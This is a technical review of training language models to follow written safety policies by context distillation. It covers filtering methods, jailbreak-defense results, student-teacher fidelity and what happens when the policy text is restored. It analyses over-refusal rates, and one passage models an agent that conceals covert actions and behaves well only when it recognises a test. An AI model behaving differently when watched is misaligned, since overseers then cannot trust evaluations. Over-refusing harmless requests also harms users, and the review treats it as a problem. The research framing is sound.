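$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|y_S|}\log p_S(y_S \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_T|}\log p_S(y_T \mid x)$$

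where $y_S$ is the answer written without the policy, $y_T$ is the answer written with it, and $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. Both probabilities come from the student, with no policy in its prompt. Dividing by length keeps long answers from looking improbable just because they are long. The score is high when the student finds its own answer natural and the policy-guided answer surprising.

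A model might write these three requests from a policy containing Clause 12. The probabilities are invented, and each is the geometric mean of the token probabilities in an answer.

| Request | Student's own answer | Policy-guided answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for four tablets because of body weight | 0.80 | 0.20 | $\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.20 = 1.39$ |
| Asks for the normal dose, "no need for sources" | 0.80 | 0.60 | $\ln 0.80 - \ln 0.60 = 0.29$ |
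| Asks how to poison someone with painkillers | 0.90 | 0.85 | $\ln 0.90 - \ln 0.85 = 0.06$ |

The filter would rightly discard the request about poisoning, because the student already refuses it. If it kept only one request, it would also discard the one about the normal dose, where the policy only adds a citation. The filter can therefore drop requests for a rule that changes a few words in every answer and keep those for a rule that reverses some answers, even if the developer considers both rules important. STAR-1 avoided a similar problem by removing examples from the most common categories. PolicyAlign ranks all requests together, so a developer who wanted the filter to keep requests for every clause would have to reserve places for each one.

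A high score also doesn't mean the policy-guided answer is right. If the teacher misinterprets a request and writes something irrelevant, the student will likely assign that answer a low probability too, and the request will score well.

PolicyAlign moves the teacher's weights 1% of the way toward the student's after each update, whereas some other methods keep the teacher frozen. After the 50 updates of the main experiment, the original weights still make up about 60% of the teacher ($0.99^{50} \approx 0.605$), so the teacher changes much more slowly than in the runs that Ye and colleagues found unstable.

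### What the filter and the training achieved

Wu and colleagues tested the filter on Qwen2.5-7B by comparing it with random selection of the same number of requests. Defense success is the share of adversarial requests that do not lead to an unsafe answer. WildJailbreak contains jailbreaks modeled on real users' tactics, and Fortress contains adversarial requests about national security and public safety.

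| Defense success (%) | Untrained | Random requests | Filtered requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 37.7 | 74.1 | 87.6 |
| Fortress | 39.0 | 72.0 | 84.2 |

Random requests written from the policy gave most of the improvement. The filter stopped about half of the attacks that still succeeded without it, and left the model about as willing to answer harmless requests. More data also helped, though increasing the number of requests from 500 to 1,000 helped more than increasing it from 1,000 to 2,000.

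The team based the policy for the main experiment on a document by NIST, the US standards agency, about the risks of generative AI. The table shows the average attack success rate over four tests and the share of XSTest's harmless requests that the model fully answered.

| | Attack success (%): untrained / policy in prompt / after training | Harmless requests answered (%): untrained / policy in prompt / after training |
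|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.3 / 8.2 / 4.7 | 92.0 / 68.8 / 90.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.5 / 19.3 / 7.0 | 94.4 / 85.2 / 88.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23.9 / 7.5 / 3.0 | 96.4 / 82.4 / 90.4 |

The averages include two tests of direct harmful requests, on which Qwen2.5-7B was already unsafe less than 3% of the time. Nearly all of its improvement came on the jailbreaks, where attack success fell from 62% to 12% on WildJailbreak and from 61% to 15% on Fortress. Other researchers wrote those jailbreaks, so the student's training helped on requests beyond those from GPT-5.4.

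After training, all three models answered more of the harmless requests than they did with the policy in the prompt. This may be partly because GPT-5.4 wrote only policy-violating requests for the training set, so training didn't directly teach the student to copy the teacher's excessive caution on harmless ones. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B answered only 81.6% of the harmless requests after ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers to policy-based requests. That fine-tuning also lowered the model's average score on knowledge, science and mathematics from 43.8 to 38.0, while the PolicyAlign student scored 44.6.

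The number of training requests a policy needs probably depends on how many different behaviors it requires. Fu and colleagues trained two small models on 8 to 128 harmful requests and one to ten times as many harmless ones. OPSA had a better combined score for safety and over-refusal than off-policy ThinkSafe in 46 of the 48 comparisons. But OPSA's teacher gets the same instruction for every harmful request, which is to refuse, and the models could already do that. A few dozen examples may be enough to bring out a single familiar behavior, but they couldn't cover a policy with 50 clauses that each require a different answer.

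### Medicine, law and finance

Professional codes are closer to that kind of policy. Wu and colleagues adapted three of them: the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics, the American Bar Association's rules of professional conduct, and the CFA Institute's code for investment professionals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B for each field, this time with 100 updates. GPT-4o scored the answers to unsafe requests from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

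| Field and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, MedSafetyBench | 1.75 | 1.10 |
| Law, GuardSet-X | 3.94 | 2.08 |
| Finance, GuardSet-X | 4.29 | 2.21 |
| Finance, Trident | 1.93 | 1.13 |

The medical score and one of the financial scores ended close to the minimum. On GuardSet-X, which includes requests strengthened with attack techniques, training made the models much safer, but they still gave some harmful answers.

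PolicyAlign mostly preserved professional knowledge. Accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 58.9% to 57.3%, compared with 46.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. On questions about company finances, the PolicyAlign student matched the original model at 42%, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered the score to 35%. The student still answered more than 99% of harmless financial requests, compared with 86% after ordinary fine-tuning.

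These tests measure harm in general, not compliance with particular clauses. The legal code has rules on reasonable fees, conflicts of interest and duties to former clients. A student could have a low average harmfulness score and still have learned nothing about fees, if GPT-5.4 wrote few requests about them or the filter removed those it wrote. A developer could easily check the coverage by labeling each training request with the clause it tests and counting the labels before training starts. Testing the student on each clause after training would be better still, but would take more work.

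The experiments also covered only single requests in plain text. A user might ask for the normal dose, mention a body weight two messages later, and only then ask about four tablets. PolicyAlign's training and testing included no conversations like this. Wu and colleagues assume that the policy is clear and usable as written, but real policies may be long and ambiguous or contain overlapping rules.

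### Images and ambiguous requests

Images add combinations that a set of text requests cannot cover. For example, the question "How many more can I take?" and a photograph of a blister pack are each ordinary alone. If the pack is empty, the two together suggest that the user may already have taken too much, and Clause 12 requires the response to put the emergency number first.

Deng, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language Models Stay Helpful When Facing Implicit Risks?*, trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 1,447 examples, each pairing an image with a request. The method resembles on-policy context distillation, but the teacher's prompt contained a note specific to each example instead of a general policy. Each note described what the image and request showed, what remained uncertain and which harmless explanations were plausible. Across two tests combined, the share of answers that were both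 safe and helpful rose from 43.9% to 53.5%.

The content of the notes strongly affected the teacher's answers. Before any training and without notes, the teacher answered 25.0% of a set of diagnostic requests safely and helpfully. With notes from an earlier dataset, which often included guesses about bad intentions, this success rate fell to 11.7%, and the share of answers that opened with a refusal rose from 12.9% to 45.0%. With the new notes, the success rate was 41.7%. When the researchers gave the teacher a new-style note written for a different image, it was 23.3%, so more text about safety didn't help by itself.

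Deng and colleagues also kept harmless and ambiguous examples in the training set. Such examples are necessary when a clause distinguishes between similar cases. For instance, a student model trained only on requests for excessive doses gets no direct training to answer someone who asks for the normal dose.

Including ordinary requests isn't enough if the teacher handles them badly. The student copies the teacher on every request in the training set, so broader coverage also spreads the teacher's faults. Wen and colleagues trained their student on about 9,000 examples, including 3,000 on general subjects and 300 chosen to counter over-refusal, and it still became curt and overcautious. Their constitution had separate instructions for low-risk requests, but the teacher was still too cautious.

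### Languages and ciphers left out of training

A request can also differ from the training data in form rather than subject. Someone might ask in Swahili about four tablets, or write the question in a cipher, when all the training requests were in plain English. OpenAI tested deliberative alignment on languages and encodings that it had left out of the safety training. It reports "strong generalization to out-of-distribution safety scenarios", which are situations unlike those in training. Its announcement gives no figures, so readers can't tell how much weaker the protection is for requests in unfamiliar forms.

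The o1 trace in which the model decodes a cipher suggests why the method might generalize in this way. Once the model had decoded the request into plain English, the text resembled its training traces. Reasoning can thus make an unfamiliar request familiar, as long as the model can decode it and does so before it starts to answer. A student that learned only final answers can't write out this decoding step before answering.

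Zvi Mowshowitz expected the approach to work on most jailbreaks then in circulation, because a model that first identifies what the user is really asking can recognize them. This step helps with disguised requests, but not with a request whose plain meaning falls under a clause that the training never covered.

Translation is more complicated than a cipher, because a model may reason in the user's language rather than convert everything to English. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”* describes a small course project that extended STAR-1's policy-based training to several languages, using a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Whether the model was safe in the other languages or only in English could depend on whether the reasoning traces were translated along with the requests. One would expect this from the loss, because English traces don't directly train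 a student on the tokens it will need to reason about tablets in Swahili. A single small model is limited evidence, however, and larger models may transfer more between languages.

Adding more languages can also make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to reproduce the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini. They hoped to protect them against jailbreaks in other languages, but found that the training compromised the models' safety. The result applies only indirectly here because they distilled another model's refusals rather than a written policy. Still, it suggests that training a student on refusals in a language may not make it safe in that language.

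### Tasks left out of training

A new request can require an agent to take a different series of actions, not just give a different answer. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent's safety carries over to new tasks as well as its basic competence does.

One experiment is close to context distillation of a policy. The teacher, GPT-5.2, carried out tasks in simulated customer-management software, such as creating an account with a given name and email address. In one condition, its prompt included safety requirements, such as notifying the user before saving personal information and warning about an invalid email address. In the other, the prompt omitted them. The student, Llama-3.2-1B, which has about a billion parameters, learned to imitate the teacher from the task descriptions and the software's pages. The table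 gives the distance between the student's output and the teacher's.

| Teacher's prompt | Error on tasks seen in training | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| With safety requirements | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without them | 15.8 | 16.9 |

On familiar tasks, the student imitated both teachers about equally well. On new tasks, its imitation error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and by only 7% with the other. A developer who tested only familiar tasks would have missed the difference. The error measures how much the student differs from its teacher, which is not the same as how often it behaves unsafely, because some differences from a safe teacher can be harmless.

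Slutzky and colleagues argue that the cause lies partly in safety itself, not just in the training method. A small change in a task can require a large change in the safe way to do it. For example, saving a customer's job title takes almost the same clicks as saving their home address, so a student that has learned one can probably do the other. But a rule about personal information may require a notice for only one of them.

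Mathematicians measure this with a Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in its input:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(K) = \sup_{Q_1 \neq Q_2} \frac{\lVert K(Q_1) - K(Q_2) \rVert}{\lVert Q_1 - Q_2 \rVert}$$

Here $Q$ describes a task and $K(Q)$ is the best way to carry it out. A function with a large constant is generally harder to learn from limited examples, because each known case is less informative about similar ones. For a standard problem in control engineering, Slutzky and colleagues proved that a safety requirement, robustness to disturbances, can increase the constant by any factor, depending on the system. The proof doesn't guarantee an increase for every system, since the guaranteed factor is below 1 for some, but the constant was consistently larger with the requirement in their numerical tests.

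They found the same pattern with a simulated drone that had to fly to new places. Its error was 145 when it had learned from a teacher that avoided forbidden areas and 25 when the teacher ignored them. Both errors were below 1 for places seen in training.

The language-model experiment trained one small student on fixed examples, and a larger student or on-policy training might narrow the gap. Still, the experiment suggests that rewording the same few tasks is a poor way to widen coverage. A developer training a model to follow a rule about personal information would do better to vary the tasks, including pairs that look alike but where the rule applies to only one.

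OpenAI's 2025 anti-scheming training applied deliberative alignment to covert actions, which are things an agent does and conceals from the people it works for. No training set can list every opportunity for concealment, so such training is useful only if it generalizes.

Testing whether the training reduces covert action in real work is difficult, because a model may recognize the test. Suppose an agent acts covertly in 5% of the runs it takes for real work and never in those it recognizes as tests. If it recognizes 20% of the tests before training and 80% afterwards, the measured rate falls from 4% to 1%, even though its conduct in real work hasn't changed. Training on traces that discuss rules against deception could plausibly increase this recognition, since the model learns to look for the rule that a situation involves. Researchers can sort the runs by whether the trace mentions a test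 and compare the rates, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it in the trace.

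## How closely the trained model matches the prompted one

A developer who has trained Clause 12 into a student model can compare it with the teacher, which still has the clause in its prompt. The claim that the two models match can mean three things, and most published results support only the weakest.

### Three standards of fidelity

The weakest standard for a match is that the trained model and the prompted one give unsafe answers to harmful requests at the same average rate, and refuse harmless requests at the same average rate. A stricter standard is that they make the same decision on each request. The strictest is that they have the same distribution over answers, so both models give any particular answer to a request with the same probability.

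Suppose a tester sends both models ten requests about medicines:

| Request | What the user wants | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Too high a dose | Refuses | Complies |
| 2–5 | Too high a dose | Refuses | Refuses |
| 6 | Too high a dose | Complies | Refuses |
| 7 | The normal dose | Refuses | Complies |
| 8–9 | The normal dose | Complies | Complies |
| 10 | The normal dose | Complies | Refuses |

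The trained and prompted models each refuse six of the ten requests. They each approve one of six excessive doses and refuse one of four ordinary questions, but they disagree on requests 1, 6, 7 and 10.

If two models refuse shares $a$ and $b$ of the same requests, the share on which they disagree must lie between

$$|a-b| \quad\text{and}\quad \min(a+b,\; 2-a-b)$$

If the trained and prompted models each refuse 60% of the same set of requests, they could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 80% of them. If each refuses 97%, they can disagree on at most 6%. Equal refusal rates are therefore good evidence that the models agree only when the rates are close to 0% or 100%.

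A model may decide the same request differently each time, which complicates comparing the teacher and student request by request. If the teacher refuses a request with probability $p$, two of its answers will differ with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 18% when $p$ is 0.9 and 50% when $p$ is 0.5. Testers should measure this baseline by running the teacher twice before they attribute disagreement to the student. A single decision per request also doesn't show how often each model refuses. If the teacher refuses with probability 0.9 and the student with 0.6, both usually refuse, but the student complies four times as often.

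Context distillation aims at the strictest standard, since its loss, as *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) defines it, is the divergence between the two models' token probabilities. A small enough divergence guarantees similar rates. If the KL divergence over whole answers is $D$, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of refusing, or of any other kind of answer, to

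$$|p_T - p_S| \le \sqrt{D/2}$$

When $D$ is 0.02 nats, the two probabilities differ by at most 10 percentage points. But researchers usually report the loss per token, and 0.001 nats per token adds up to 0.2 nats over a 200-token answer, which allows a difference of up to 32 points.

Published comparisons between students and prompted teachers nearly all use average rates. Ye and colleagues train toward the teacher's distribution but report only accuracy, and *PolicyAlign* reports attack success and over-refusal. The distilled models of 2021 matched the prompted models on average toxicity, at least at the larger sizes. Raters preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, but they were judging quality, not whether the two models made the same decisions. The strictest standard is matching the teacher's output distribution, and the closest published evidence on it is Anthropic's 2022 remark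 that the loss of its largest student fell to very low values.

### A guideline that the model wrote for itself

When a student falls short of its teacher, retention measures how much of the policy's benefit survived training. With $S$ as the score on some test, it is

$$\frac{S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}{S_{\text{prompted}} - S_{\text{untrained}}}$$

*Self-Guided Adaptive Safety Alignment* gives the figures needed to calculate this for a safety text. Its method, SGASA, is meant for a new style of jailbreak that existing rules don't cover well:

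1. The team gives a model a small set of requests labeled harmful or harmless. The model writes many more, and keeps those whose label it confirms in a majority of repeated checks.
2. The model writes a guideline for telling harmful requests from harmless look-alikes. The instructions ask it to go by intent, by whether there is a real target and by how usable the answer would be, and to ignore the wording of the examples.
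3. It tries the guideline on 100 requests of each kind, then rewrites it after seeing up to eight harmful requests that it answered and eight harmless ones that it refused. It repeats this until it has four revisions.
4. It scores all five versions on another 100 requests of each kind and keeps the best.
5. The model answers requests with the guideline in its prompt. A rule-based check discards any answer that complies with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. The team then removes the guideline and fine-tunes the model on 200 of the remaining answers of each kind.
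6. The fine-tuned model answers requests several times each, without the guideline. Where some answers are right and others wrong, the team trains it to prefer the right ones, using 240 such pairs. This technique is called direct preference optimization, or DPO.

Training happens in steps 5 and 6, which both train the student on requests without the guideline. If all of the student's answers to a request in step 6 are wrong, the method can add the guideline back to get a right answer, but it still trains the student on the request without it.

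The guideline's wording made a large difference. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 wrote that a model should refuse to simulate unethical actions "even in a fictional context", while the 4-billion-parameter model wrote that a model should respond as usual to clearly fictional requests. When the smaller model used the larger one's guideline, its combined score on WildJailbreak rose from 77.6 to 92.8. Larger models didn't always write better guidelines, though, as the 14-billion-parameter model's did worse on average than the 8-billion-parameter model's.

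The team trained only the two larger models. The table shows these models' results on WildJailbreak, and its combined score is the average of the other two columns.

| | Harmful requests handled safely (%) | Harmless requests not refused (%) | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-8B:** untrained | 48.6 | 96.7 | 72.6 |
| Guideline in prompt | 95.7 | 96.2 | 96.0 |
| After fine-tuning | 90.0 | 83.3 | 86.7 |
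| After DPO | 87.6 | 84.3 | 86.0 |
| **Qwen3-14B:** untrained | 52.4 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Guideline in prompt | 92.4 | 96.2 | 94.3 |
| After fine-tuning | 94.3 | 80.9 | 87.6 |
| After DPO | 94.3 | 81.9 | 88.1 |

With the guideline in the prompt, the combined score rose by 23.4 points for the 8B model and 20.0 for the 14B model. Fine-tuning kept 14.1 and 13.3 of those points, so retention was about 60% and 67%. With DPO, retention was similar, at 57% and 69%. These percentages are imprecise because human graders' scores for the fine-tuned models differed from the automatic ones by 6.9 points on average. An error that large in the combined score would shift the 8B model's retention by 29 percentage points.

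The combined figure also doesn't show where the loss occurred. On harmful requests alone, retention was 88% for the 8B model and 105% for the 14B model, which was slightly safer than its prompted teacher. On harmless requests, the guideline had barely increased refusals in the prompted models, but both students refused many more. The 14B teacher refused 3.8% of them and its student 19.1%, so the two must have disagreed on at least 15%. Step 5 may have contributed, because it accepted only refusals as right answers to harmful requests and so gave the student no examples of safe partial help.

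One of the paper's examples is a harmless request for a whimsical farewell scene that stresses the characters' consent. The fine-tuned 8B model reasoned that it should write the scene, then refused. After DPO, it wrote the scene. This is a single chosen case, but it suggests that the fine-tuned model had learned to tell harmless requests from harmful ones and didn't always act on the distinction.

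On WildJailbreak, the 8B model scored 90.9 and the 14B model scored 90.2 with a short, general safety prompt left in place. Both students scored lower, although they needed no extra text.

Fine-tuning improved the students' scores on some tests they had not trained for. On MaliciousEducator, which disguises harmful requests as teaching material, the 14B student's score rose from 48.9 to 93.3 and the 8B student's from 53.3 to 87.8. Prompted models with guidelines written for that dataset scored 94.4 and 96.7, so the 14B student nearly matched a teacher with a more suitable text. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, fine-tuning reduced attack success from 63% to 41% for the 8B model and from 60% to 33% for the 14B model. The paper reports no HarmBench results with the guideline in the prompt, so we can't tell how closely the students match the prompted models on that test.

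### Seven teachers and six students

SGASA uses the same model as teacher and student. Pathmanathan and Huang used different models, pairing each of seven teachers, which ranged from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, with each of six students.

Larger teachers generally gave fewer harmful answers to the training requests, but the students of safer teachers weren't consistently safer. This mismatch appeared even though some teachers and students came from the same base model, and reinforcement learning didn't remove it. A developer therefore has to test each pairing of teacher and student.

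Teacher size had a clearer effect on general ability. After training on traces from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its performance on mathematics and general knowledge. Weak teachers sometimes produced safer students, but these students lost much of their general ability.

The study doesn't compare teacher and student on the same test requests, so it doesn't report how much of the teacher's behavior the student retains or how often the two agree. It does show that a student's unsafe answers tend to resemble its behavior before training. Token predictions separated safe from unsafe answers only noisily, probably because most tokens in an answer have little to do with safety. Internal representations at the last token separated them more clearly.

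A simple model of this is a student that acts like its teacher with probability $\lambda$ and like its former self the rest of the time. If $u_T$ and $u_0$ are the unsafe rates of the teacher and the untrained model, the student's rate is

$$u_S = \lambda u_T + (1-\lambda)u_0$$

and its retention on safety is exactly $\lambda$. With an untrained rate of 50%, a teacher's rate of 5% and $\lambda = 0.8$, the student gives unsafe answers 14% of the time, mostly in its old manner.

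This fits the resemblance that Pathmanathan and Huang found, but it can't fully explain every student's behavior. A mixture's refusal rate always lies between those of its two components, yet the SGASA students refused far more harmless requests than either the untrained model or the prompted one. Training must therefore have added something that neither had.

### Whether a student can beat its teacher

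A student trained by context distillation can outperform its prompted teacher, even though the loss is lowest when their distributions are equal and contains no reward for a better answer. The students trained by Ye and colleagues scored higher than the prompted models, and *PolicyAlign*'s students were both safer and more willing to answer harmless requests.

An imperfect copy can outscore its teacher if the differences between them happen to raise its score. But such a student fails the stricter standards. *PolicyAlign*'s smallest student and its prompted counterpart differed by 21 percentage points in the share of harmless XSTest requests they answered, so they must have disagreed on at least 21% of those requests.

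Some other cases where the trained model beat the prompted one are weaker counterexamples than they appear. In *UniSD* (2026), a student model with no context averaged 73.3 across six benchmarks, while the best prompted setup averaged 69.0. But the method used added contexts to check how reliable the training answers were, rather than as a source of answers to imitate. Adding examples to the prompt also made the original model worse on one programming test. The student model trained by Liu and colleagues (2024) beat the same base model with a safety prompt in 47% of comparisons and lost in 18%, but its training also included examples of what to avoid.

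The choice of training requests probably partly explains how closely a student that imitates a prompted teacher matches it. *PolicyAlign* filters these requests so that the student copies the teacher where the policy makes the most difference, but not on harmless requests where the teacher is too cautious.

Filtering the teacher's answers has a similar effect. Suppose the teacher follows Clause 12 in 80% of its answers and a filter catches half of the failures. The remaining answers follow the clause

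$$\frac{0.80}{0.80 + 0.10} \approx 89\%$$

of the time, so the student is learning from a better teacher than the one in the comparison. This may be why the larger SGASA student was safer than its prompted teacher on harmful requests. The improvement comes from the labels that the filter uses, though, and not from the policy text. Nor does filtering always work, since SGASA discarded every refusal of a harmless request and its students still refused too often.

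Ye and colleagues kept their teacher frozen and didn't filter its predictions. Some other methods update the teacher during training, which can improve the behavior the student learns to match. Suppose that putting the text in the prompt closes a fraction $\kappa$ of the gap between a model's behavior and the ideal. A student that perfectly copies a frozen teacher closes only that fraction. If the teacher then gets the student's weights and is prompted with the text again, it may close the same fraction of the remaining gap, which would leave $(1-\kappa)^n$ of the original gap after $n$ rounds. With $\kappa = 0.6$, that is 40% after one round, 16% after two and about 6% after three.

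In practice, a teacher model that is updated toward its student also picks up the student's mistakes. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) used 1,200 training runs to compare frozen teachers with ones that moved 2%, 5%, 10% or 25% of the way toward the student after each step. The students' accuracy rose with the update rate and then fell. On base-nine arithmetic, where the model had to stop reading numbers as base ten, Qwen2.5-7B scored 42 points higher with the best update rate than with a frozen teacher. On tool use and chemistry, a frozen teacher was nearly the best. At the 25% rate, Qwen2.5-7B ended at or below its untrained accuracy on every task.

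This helps reconcile the conflicting results on frozen and moving teachers, though the teachers in these runs saw the worked answer to each problem instead of a general policy. Zuin and colleagues also found a limit to the advantage of training on the student's own answers. On the two tasks that contradicted the model's habits, training on teacher-written answers raised accuracy by a median of 8 points more than training on the student's own, and affected general abilities almost equally. A student rarely writes the beginning of an answer it isn't inclined to give, so the teacher gets few chances to correct it there. A clause that goes against a model's usual behavior might therefore need some teacher-written answers.

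### Teachers that misapply the policy

A student can also beat its teacher because the teacher is far from perfect. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models apply a policy in their prompt. The benchmark has 1,000 user-chatbot conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The model must list exactly the rules that the conversation breaks, usually about six. The two best models got the list exactly right in only about 35% of cases.

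| Type of policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5: exact list (%) | Claude Opus 4.7: exact list (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0 | 58.1 |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3 | 30.4 |
| The same structure in invented concepts | 33 | 12.9 | 13.7 |

Because the measure requires an exact list, scores can be low even when a model judges most rules correctly. If errors on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5 would need to judge only about 96% of individual rules correctly to reach 54% on the easiest policies, and about 94% to reach 13% on the hardest. The models also judged finished conversations, whereas a teacher has to write an answer. Still, many teachers in distillation experiments are much smaller than these models, and real policies have many exceptions.

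Models sometimes treated a statement the chatbot had only quoted or denied as one it endorsed. They also applied exceptions because of a single suggestive phrase. Similar errors could easily affect Clause 12. For example, a teacher might put the emergency number first because a user who only wants the normal dose mentions a grandmother who once took too many tablets.

Whether a student can improve on an imperfect teacher depends on the pattern of the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher handles seven of ten similar requests correctly and gets three wrong because of distracting words. A student that hasn't learned to react to those words gives the right answer a probability of about 0.7 on all ten. Sampling from those probabilities will still produce the right answer only 70% of the time on average. But if the most probable answer is always chosen, or if reverse KL has led the student to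 settle on the more common answer, the student could be right on all ten. Training on many questions can average out a teacher's mistakes in this way only when the mistakes are in the minority. If the teacher misreads an exception every time, the student will learn the same misreading.

A developer can tell which differences are improvements by running the prompted teacher and the trained student on the same requests and having a judge with the policy text examine every disagreement. Suppose the student follows the policy on 30 more requests out of 1,000 than the teacher does. It may have corrected 30 of the teacher's mistakes and made no new ones, or it may have corrected 130 and broken the policy on 100 requests that the teacher handled correctly. The average score is the same in both cases.

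## What happens when the policy text is put back

Tests of a distilled student usually leave the policy text out of its prompt, but in deployment the prompt may well include it. For example, a company building a pharmacy app on a model trained on Clause 12 might paste the clause into its system prompt as a precaution.

In *When Context Returns*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that restoring the text often made distilled models worse, which they call context-induced degradation. They compare restoring it to letting a student who has memorized a textbook consult it, which one would expect to help a little or do nothing. They argue that a model that has really absorbed a text should give the same answers with or without it, a property they call context invariance.

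### Counting overturned answers

Wang and colleagues distilled a text into a student in 14 combinations of model and task, building on the on-policy method and code of Ye and colleagues. They then tested each student with and without the text in its prompt. Their harm rate is the share of a student's right answers that turn wrong when the text returns:

$$\text{harm} = P(\text{wrong with the text} \mid \text{right without it})$$

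Llama-3.2-3B was trained to follow a system prompt for medical exam questions without seeing it. After training, it answered about 374 of 500 questions correctly without the prompt. With the prompt restored, it got about 59 of those 374 wrong, a harm rate of roughly 16%, and got about 11 right that it had previously missed. Overall, restoring the prompt lowered its accuracy from 74.8% to 65.3%. Before training, the same prompt had raised accuracy from 60.0% to 73.2%.

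The 14 settings showed three patterns:

- In eight settings, the text lowered accuracy and overturned many right answers.
- In some, the student still did better with the text, which suggests that it had not fully absorbed it. One small student won 73% of its games of FrozenLake, in which a player crosses a grid without stepping into a hole, and 87% when it got its hints back.
- In the rest, the text made little difference. Qwen3-8B classified offensive statements with 78.5% accuracy without its prompt and 78.2% with it.

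Judging by the published averages, accuracy fell by 9 to 18 points in four of the eight bad cases, by 2 points in one, and by about a point or less in the other three.

### Behavior that the loss leaves free

The on-policy loss evaluates the student only without the policy text. But the same weights produce the student's answers with the text, so an update that improves the answers without it also changes the answers with it. If those answers get worse, the loss does not correct them. Wang and colleagues attribute the degradation to this.

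This doesn't predict which way the answers will drift. With a safety policy, putting the text back may add to the caution the model has already learned from it. Suppose a model refuses to state the normal dose of ibuprofen 2% of the time without Clause 12 in its prompt and 10% of the time with it. The clause multiplies the odds of refusing by about 5.4, from 1:49 to 1:9. A student that copies this teacher perfectly will refuse 10% of the time without the clause. If the clause still multiplies the odds by 5.4 when a developer puts it back, the student will refuse 38% of the time.

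Some students may have been unable to use the text even before training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model initially won 27% of its Sokoban games both with and without hints. After learning from a larger teacher that saw the hints, it won 51% without them and 33% with them. *Instruct, Not Answer* likewise found that instructions could help a student when given to its teacher but not when placed in the student's own prompt.

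A higher score without the policy text doesn't prove that the student absorbed it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* reports large gains on competition mathematics even when the teacher's context did not contain the right solution. If part of the gain comes from the training process rather than the text, there is less reason to expect the text to be redundant after training.

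### No-Context Anchoring

To fix this, Wang and colleagues add a term to the loss that compares the student with itself:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_S(\cdot \mid x)]\,\|\,p_S(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{distill}}$ is the usual on-policy loss, $p_S$ is the student, $x$ is the request and $c$ is the policy text. The weight $\beta$ was 0.5 in most runs. The new term, No-Context Anchoring, pulls the answers the student gives when it sees the text toward those it gives without it.

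The symbol $\mathrm{sg}$ stands for stop-gradient, which treats a quantity as a constant when computing an update. Suppose the student declines four tablets with probability 0.9 without Clause 12 and 0.6 with it, a divergence of about 0.23. Training could reduce the divergence by raising the 0.6 or by lowering the 0.9, which would undo what the student had learned. The stop-gradient holds the 0.9 fixed during the update, so this term works only to raise the 0.6. When the team removed the stop-gradient, the results were close to those of ordinary distillation. Reversing the direction of the KL divergence brought accuracy below that of ordinary distillation.

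The method takes little extra compute because it reuses the answers and probabilities that on-policy training already produces. Each training step adds one forward pass, in which the student computes probabilities for the same answers with the policy text in its prompt, and a backward pass to compute the gradient.

A more obvious remedy is to train the student toward the teacher both with and without the text. This ensures that the student's two sets of answers match each other only if both match the teacher exactly; otherwise, they can differ widely. Take the teacher from the example of students A and B, which refuses half the time and gives safe partial help almost as often. The student might refuse 97% of the time without the clause and give partial help 97% of the time with it. The reverse KL from the teacher is about 0.6 in both cases, but the divergence between the student's two sets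 of answers is 3.7.

Wang and colleagues tried this remedy on Llama-3.1-8B with medical questions. Accuracy with the text in the prompt fell to about 66% by step 10 before recovering, and accuracy without it rose more slowly than under the other methods. The example above probably doesn't fully explain these results, because the student began as a copy of the teacher. With the text in its prompt, it already matched the teacher, and the extra term should have helped preserve that match.

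### Results by task

Anchoring lowered the harm rate in 12 of the 14 settings, and the average reduction across all 14 was 7.2 points. The table groups the settings by task, and its harm rates are averages of the published results. Games account for about 60% of the total reduction.

| Task | Settings | Change in accuracy when the text returns, ordinary distillation (points) | Harm (%): ordinary / anchored |
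|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying offensive statements | 4 | −1.1 to +3.7 | 6.3 / 3.1 |
| Medical exam questions | 4 | −9.5 to +4.9 | 10.5 / 3.9 |
| Games | 4 | −18.2 to +13.1 | 26.2 / 10.9 |
| Mathematics | 2 | −0.1 to +1.0 | 11.5 / 10.9 |

Anchoring raised the harm rate in two settings. For the small FrozenLake student, the rate rose from 5.6% to 13.3%, and wins with the hints fell from 87% to 70%. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the harm rate rose from 7.1% to 7.5%. The text was still useful to both students, and anchoring kept them close to the weaker answers they gave without it. In one of the classification settings, anchoring also lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy with its prompt by 3 points, although the harm rate fell. Wang and colleagues suggest adjusting the anchor to how much of the text the student has absorbed.

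Some harm would occur even if the text had no effect, because answers in the games and mathematics tests are sampled at random. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time will fail 20% of its retries after a success. This may explain much of the harm on mathematics, where anchoring barely helped. The medical and classification questions have no sampling noise because the software always chose the most probable token.

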